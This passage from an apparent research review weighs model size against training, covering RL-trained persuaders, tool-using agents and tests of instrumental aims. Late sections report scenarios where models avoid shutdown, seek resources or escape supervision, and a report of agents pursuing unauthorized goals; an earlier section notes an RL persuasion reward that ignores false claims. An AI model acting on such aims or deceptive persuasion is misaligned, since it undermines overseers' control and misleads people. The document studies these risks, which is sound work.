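*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* looks at training as well as size. It builds on an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which a persuader chooses what information to reveal and a rational listener allows for that choice. Partial information can work better than either silence or full disclosure. Suppose 30% of used cars are sound and a buyer will buy only if a car is at least 50% likely to be sound. With no information, she never buys, and with full information, she buys 30% of the time. Now suppose the seller commits to an inspection that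 passes every sound car and three in seven of the others. It passes 60% of cars, half of them sound, so she buys every car that passes. (The example is invented.)

The researchers turned human debates into exercises in which one model tries to change another's rating of a claim. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to how far the listener's rating moved in the persuader's favour. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model achieved gains comparable to those of much larger models. It also did better against listeners it had not trained with. The reward depends only on the listener's final rating, so it does not penalise false claims, even though the theory assumes that listeners can interpret information correctly.

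Forty-five people read 149 of the conversations to check whether the listener's decisions were sensible. They mostly found that its decisions changed in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. But nobody measured whether the arguments changed the readers' own opinions.

A persuaded model is weak evidence that a person would be persuaded. A model can be certain and still be easily influenced, which we might not expect of a person. Gemma 27B gave the same answer to nearly every text across ten attempts, yet it was the most easily influenced model in Laustsen and colleagues' tests. Arguments may also matter differently to models. When the researchers removed the explanations and left only the answers, Llama 70B's influence on Qwen 72B rose from 0.13 to 0.53. Hiding Qwen's own earlier answer raised it to 0.76. In these cases, Qwen seems to have responded more to how the prompt presented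 the disagreement than to the strength of Llama's case.

The topic under discussion also matters. The question of whether a text is sarcastic usually has an answer that another reader might see more clearly, so changing one's mind can be sensible. A political opinion often rests on values, experience and group loyalty, which a model doesn't have in the way a person does. Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because it can train a persuader to exploit habits of its listener that people don't share. This is less likely if the persuader also succeeds with other models, but those models may have the same habits. The results are most useful for predicting how AI agents will influence one another, which is what Laustsen and colleagues set out to study.

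### Whether persuading takes a goal

None of these results requires a model to have a goal that lasts from turn to turn, even when it changes someone's mind over ten turns. The researchers told every persuading model which position to argue for, and a model can follow that instruction anew in each reply. If every reply contains several relevant facts, the conversation will contain many, whether or not the model planned them as a series.

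Conversation's advantage over a single message doesn't require a plan either. A person who talks with a model for nine minutes reads much more than 200 words and gets answers to their own objections. The reward model also picked each reply separately. It may have favoured some replies because of their effect later in the conversation, but then the foresight was in the reward model, not in the model that wrote them.

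One of the eight prompts, deep canvassing, depended on a sequence. The persuader first draws out the other person's views at length and argues only afterwards. This approach needed the most planning of the eight, but the models did worse with it than when told simply to be persuasive. They may have carried out the strategy badly, or asking questions may have left them fewer turns for presenting facts.

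Two studies offer weak evidence that models use strategies spanning several turns. In the donation trial, participants rated the AI above the canvassers for building up from small commitments to larger ones. But they rated it higher on all 14 items about how it had persuaded them, so the ratings may mostly reflect a general sense that it had been convincing. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, some exercises last several rounds, and the theory implies that a persuader can gain by holding information back until the right moment. The researchers report that stronger models adapted what they revealed over the exchange. This is closer to pursuing a goal over time, but a model could produce the same pattern by reacting only to the listener's last reply.

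Researchers could test this directly by giving the same model the whole conversation in one condition and, in the other, only the instruction, a list of facts already used and the person's latest message. If the model persuaded people equally well in both, it would not need to carry a plan from one turn to the next. Repeating the test with several sizes from one open model family would show whether larger models benefit more from the full history.

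## How much is due to size and how much to training?

Most of the models compared so far were built for use rather than for experiments, so two models that differ in size nearly always differ in training too. Either could explain a gap in their results. Some newer studies vary the training while holding size fixed, mostly with small open models that learn to use tools. Training makes a very large difference in these studies, but larger models usually still do better when they get the same training.

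### Why released models are a poor test of size

Larger models have often been trained on more text, as some were in the British conversation experiments, so some of the apparent benefit of extra parameters may come from the extra text.

Mixture-of-experts models are also hard to rank by size. Qwen3-30B-A3B, described in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token. It is larger than Qwen3-14B by total parameters but smaller than Qwen3-4B by parameters used per token.

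Distillation, which Alibaba used for the smaller Qwen3 models, can make size look less important than it is, because a small model may learn skills from a larger model that it might not have learned on its own.

Developers also retrain models without changing their size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for the original Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and for a later release of the 4-billion model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, the original 4-billion model scored 58.0, the original 8-billion model scored 63.4, and the later 4-billion model scored 69.6. The later release therefore added about twice as many points as doubling the size had, though the original 8-billion model still scored higher on one test of creative writing.

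For closed models, whose sizes and training are unpublished, outsiders can't make even these corrections.

### Why reinforcement learning can reward the pursuit of a goal

Pre-training and reinforcement learning adjust a model to raise different quantities:

pre-training: log P(next token in a real text, given the text so far)

reinforcement learning: average of R(y), where y is an attempt by the model and R is its score

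Suppose an agent that books flights checks the refund rules before it buys a ticket. Pre-training makes that step more likely only if text written by people includes it at similar points. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely if attempts that include it tend to succeed, even if the step never appeared in any text. Reinforcement learning can therefore reward an early action for a result many steps later.

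A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable.

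If a model fails all eight attempts at a task, it has no success to compare with the failures and learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while one that succeeds 20% of the time has an 83% chance. A larger model that starts out slightly better may therefore learn from many more tasks.

This supports Hägele and colleagues' view that developers have to train a language model to act as an optimizer. But the method rewards whatever came before a success, including habits that happened to work in training, so a higher score doesn't show that the model has a lasting aim.

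### Small trained agents and larger untrained ones

Earlier comparisons suggested that training matters a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 kept up a running total far longer than the equally large DeepSeek-V3, reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, and the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one. Studies of small agents give clearer evidence because the researchers control the training.

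Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained three Qwen2.5 models on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. An agent plans a trip using six search tools, and succeeds only if the plan meets every requirement, such as the budget, and breaks no rule of common sense. The models first imitated 1,198 successful attempts by a much larger DeepSeek model. They then practised on about 1,000 other requests, with partial credit for each requirement they met. The table shows their success rates on 1,000 test requests.

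| Stage of training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the task | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| After imitation | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |

Larger models did almost no better than smaller ones unless they were trained on the task. After training, even the smallest model succeeded more than twice as often as Kimi-K2.5, a far larger open model that succeeded less than 15% of the time. Size still mattered among the trained models, with the largest succeeding almost twice as often as the smallest.

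The comparison with Kimi-K2.5 is between a model trained for the task and a general model that was not. Wu and colleagues also tested whether the training helped with other tasks by giving their models seven sets of factual questions and a Wikipedia search tool. Some of the skill carried over, as the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for meeting whole groups of requirements averaged 25.6%, compared with 18.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model before any of this training. But training the 7-billion model with the partial-credit reward that worked best for it on the travel task lowered its average on these questions from 41.9% after imitation to 36.7%.

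Other studies found similar advantages for small trained models. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-8B to pick the right tools from a very large collection. The trained model did better than Llama-4-Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters, though Maverick is a mixture of experts and uses only some of them for each token, so the total exaggerates the difference in size. The skill also transferred to collections of tools from other fields. In *CM2* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools in conversations scored 8 to 12 points higher on three benchmarks than models of the same size trained by imitation.

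A small model can beat a large one for reasons other than the training under study. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) report that a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters scored 66.7% as an airline's customer service agent after they trained it, against 49.4% for GPT-4.1. But the small model had already scored 63.8% before that training, so 14.4 points of its 17.3-point lead came from whatever Qwen's developers had already done.

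### Whether training adds ability or draws it out

These gains could mean that training gives a model new abilities, or that it makes the model use abilities it already has. If training only does the second, a small model will reach its limit sooner than a large one, and size remains the more fundamental cause.

Researchers test this by letting the untrained model try many times. A model that solves a problem with probability p has this chance of solving it at least once in k attempts:

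P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will almost always fail with one attempt, but it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. If the untrained model catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts, training has mainly increased how often the model produces solutions it could already find.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that in mathematics and programming, the solutions models wrote after reinforcement learning were already among those their base models could produce. The range of problems the models could solve often narrowed as training went on. Distillation, however, could introduce new patterns of reasoning from a stronger model. On this account, a small model can learn abilities from a large one that it would not gain through reinforcement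 learning alone.

Agents may be an exception. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning and another by imitating expert solutions, using the same 200 questions that required searching. They gave the original model and both trained versions 64 attempts at each new question, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. Of 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality, the original model solved 77 at least once, the reinforcement-trained version 81, and the imitation-trained version 73.

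Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but the evidence is thin, because the agent gained only five questions and lost one. Chance alone would split six changed questions at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Some of the gains may also not be new abilities, since a model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail 64 attempts in a row about half the time. The evidence that reinforcement learning and imitation had different effects is stronger. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time.

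They attribute the result to training that gave more weight to strategies the model already had, especially strategies for combining the information it found. This sounds like training drew out existing ability, though they describe the result as expanding it.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, show how both descriptions could be right. Their trained agents outperformed the originals at every number of attempts. But when they put a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in identical situations before and after training, the trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of cases on a programming task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. It did better mainly after something had gone wrong. When the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better action in about two-thirds of cases on both tasks.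 Starting from the same mistakes, it finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original.

The trained model's individual actions were also fairly typical of the original model, but the original gave whole successful sequences a much lower probability than the trained model did. As an invented example, suppose a task needs 20 particular steps. A model that takes each step half the time completes the sequence about once in a million attempts, while one that takes each step 90% of the time completes it in about 12% of attempts. Training that raised the probability of each step from 50% to 90% would make a practically impossible task possible without adding any new step.

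Size also seemed to help least with recovering from mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models were no less prone to repeating their own errors, and *LUMINA* found them no better at limiting the damage. Perhaps size mostly reduces the number of mistakes while training improves what a model does after one, but nobody seems to have compared the two effects in one experiment. Zhu and colleagues' trained agents lost much, and sometimes all, of their lead when they had only a few turns.

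### Whether larger models gain more from the same training

On TravelPlanner, reinforcement learning added 26 points to the success rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 35 to the 3-billion model's and 43 to the 7-billion model's. These results seem to support the view that training improves larger models more, but point gains are an imperfect comparison because a model that starts near zero or near 100% has trouble gaining many points.

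Comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, partly corrects for this. The odds rose by a factor of 6.7 at 1.5 billion parameters (from 0.074 to 0.495), 6.4 at 3 billion, and 6.9 at 7 billion. By this measure, the same training helped every size about equally, and the larger models stayed ahead because they started with higher odds. Whether size and training reinforce each other therefore depends on how researchers measure the gain.

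Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, found the opposite pattern on a simpler skill. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to write correct calls to software tools. On one of their three datasets, training by imitation raised the smallest model's score from 66.0% to 85.6% and the largest model's from 78.3% to 88.7%. The smallest model gained more in both percentage points and odds, and after training it scored higher than the largest had before training. Reinforcement learning also helped the smallest model more, raising its score by 13.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the largest.

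The tasks probably explain the difference. The smallest model could already write most of these calls correctly, so it had plenty of successes to learn from, and the largest had less room to improve. On TravelPlanner, by contrast, a model has to get many dependent steps right before it succeeds at all. Laskar and colleagues found that imitation usually worked better when the test resembled the training data. That also fits, because a single correct call requires little of the foresight that outcome rewards can teach.

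Modecrua and colleagues' airline results provide almost no evidence about the effect of size. Their 30-billion-parameter model gained 11.5 points and their 4-billion one gained 2.9, but the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses fewer parameters per token than the smaller one. It also came from an older generation and started from a lower score.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, in mathematics, larger models learned more from the same number of examples and the same amount of compute. The advantage shrank with each increase in size and seemed to approach a limit.

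### Does training produce instrumental aims?

Avoiding shutdown, gaining resources and escaping supervision would help with almost any goal. Researchers call such aims instrumental, and worry that training a model to reach goals might also teach it to pursue these aims. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues released InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios, to test whether reinforcement-trained models are more likely to pursue them. In one scenario, an AI organising a climate conference learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. It has to explain how it would deal with them, including any steps that people might not notice. Another model then judges whether the answer shows an instrumental aim.

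*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) applied the test to OLMo-3, an open model family whose developers publish versions from different points in training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the judge flagged 25.0% of answers after imitation and 38.2% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. During reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the rate peaked at 46.1% and then fell to 11.8%. Comparing only the start and the peak would have suggested that reinforcement learning increases instrumental aims.

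The 32-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end of training. The later training therefore lowered the rate by about 13 points at both sizes, and the larger model's rate was about 10 points higher at both stages. The difference between sizes is uncertain because it rests on few scenarios. At the end of training, the judge flagged 13 scenarios for the larger model alone and 5 for the smaller alone, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

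The fall may also come from how the answers were measured rather than from a change in the model's aims. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, so if the model's reasoning grew longer during training, more of the later answers might have ended before the model proposed anything. They suggest that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little reason to seek power. If so, the result might not hold for agents rewarded for broader kinds of success.

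*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, each at three stages of training, on the same scenarios. Each prompt included a short added instruction either to preserve the model's ability to act or to be open and accept human control.

| Model | Flagged when told to preserve its ability to act | Flagged when told to accept control |
|---|---|---|
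| 4 billion, base | 66% | 24% |
| 30 billion, base | 60% | 25% |
| 4 billion, instruction-trained | 72% | 4% |
| 30 billion, instruction-trained | 82% | 3% |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 82% | 10% |
| 30 billion, reasoning | 73% | 4% |

The added sentence had a far larger effect than size. It changed the base models' rates by 35 to 42 points and the post-trained models' rates by 68 to 79, so post-training mainly made the models better at following whichever instruction they received. Hoscilowicz notes that the larger post-trained models had lower rates when told to accept control, but for the instruction-trained pair the difference is a single scenario. The larger model in that pair is again the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token.

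Answers to imaginary scenarios may also differ from what agents do. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on realistic, low-stakes computer tasks in which breaking an instruction could be useful. Most models rarely broke one, and two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases. This suggests that something particular to those two models matters, though it could be their training, design or size.

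METR reported in August 2026 that heavily trained agents had pursued goals nobody had authorized. We can't attribute this to size, because the agents' developer doesn't publish parameter counts. Outsiders also can't compare the agents with a smaller model that had the same training, or with an equally large model that didn't.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The most informative experiment would put models of every size through every stage of training. Researchers might train five ordinary models, from about 0.5 to 30 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, with no distillation between them. They would keep four versions of each: the base model, one trained by imitation, one given further imitation, and one given reinforcement learning on outcomes instead. The further imitation should use as much compute as the reinforcement learning, so that the last version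 doesn't have the advantage of more training.

A single reinforcement learning recipe could favour some model sizes over others. On TravelPlanner, a recipe with more exploration raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 30.1% to 37.5% but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 62.8% to 58.3%. The researchers should try several recipes at every size, and report both the best result and the result with one fixed recipe. The training tasks should also differ from the test tasks, or the scores will partly reflect practice on the test.

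All 20 models would then take the same four kinds of test:

- **Text:** whether short messages are legible and on topic, and how often long stories contradict themselves.
- **Planning:** whether a model writes "an" because "accountant" comes next, and whether it can solve the disguised block puzzles.
- **Task pursuit:** Everitt and colleagues' score, with each model's abilities measured again after every stage of training.
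- **Persuasion:** how far conversations with the model change people's opinions, compared with a control group.

For each test, the researchers could fit a formula with a term for size, a term for training and a term for the two together:

score = a + b × log₁₀(N / N₀) + c × T + d × T × log₁₀(N / N₀)

N₀ is the size of the smallest model, and T is 1 after reinforcement learning and 0 after the matching amount of imitation. Reinforcement learning adds c points to the smallest model. A tenfold increase in size adds b points without reinforcement learning and b + d with it. If d is positive, larger models gain more from reinforcement learning, and if it is negative, the training partly makes up for small size. Because the TravelPlanner gains looked so different in points and in odds, the researchers should choose which to use before they see the results.

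Measuring persuasion would be the most expensive part. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing two models with a margin of error of 2 points would take about 1,250 people per model. Twenty models would need 25,000 people plus a control group, close to the number in the 2024 experiment on written messages. The base models would have to continue a transcript in which one speaker is already arguing for the assigned position.

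Researchers could start with the cheaper tests on OLMo-3, which has published versions from several stages of training. Comparing its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models would give a first estimate of d, but two sizes aren't enough to show whether the benefit of size levels off.
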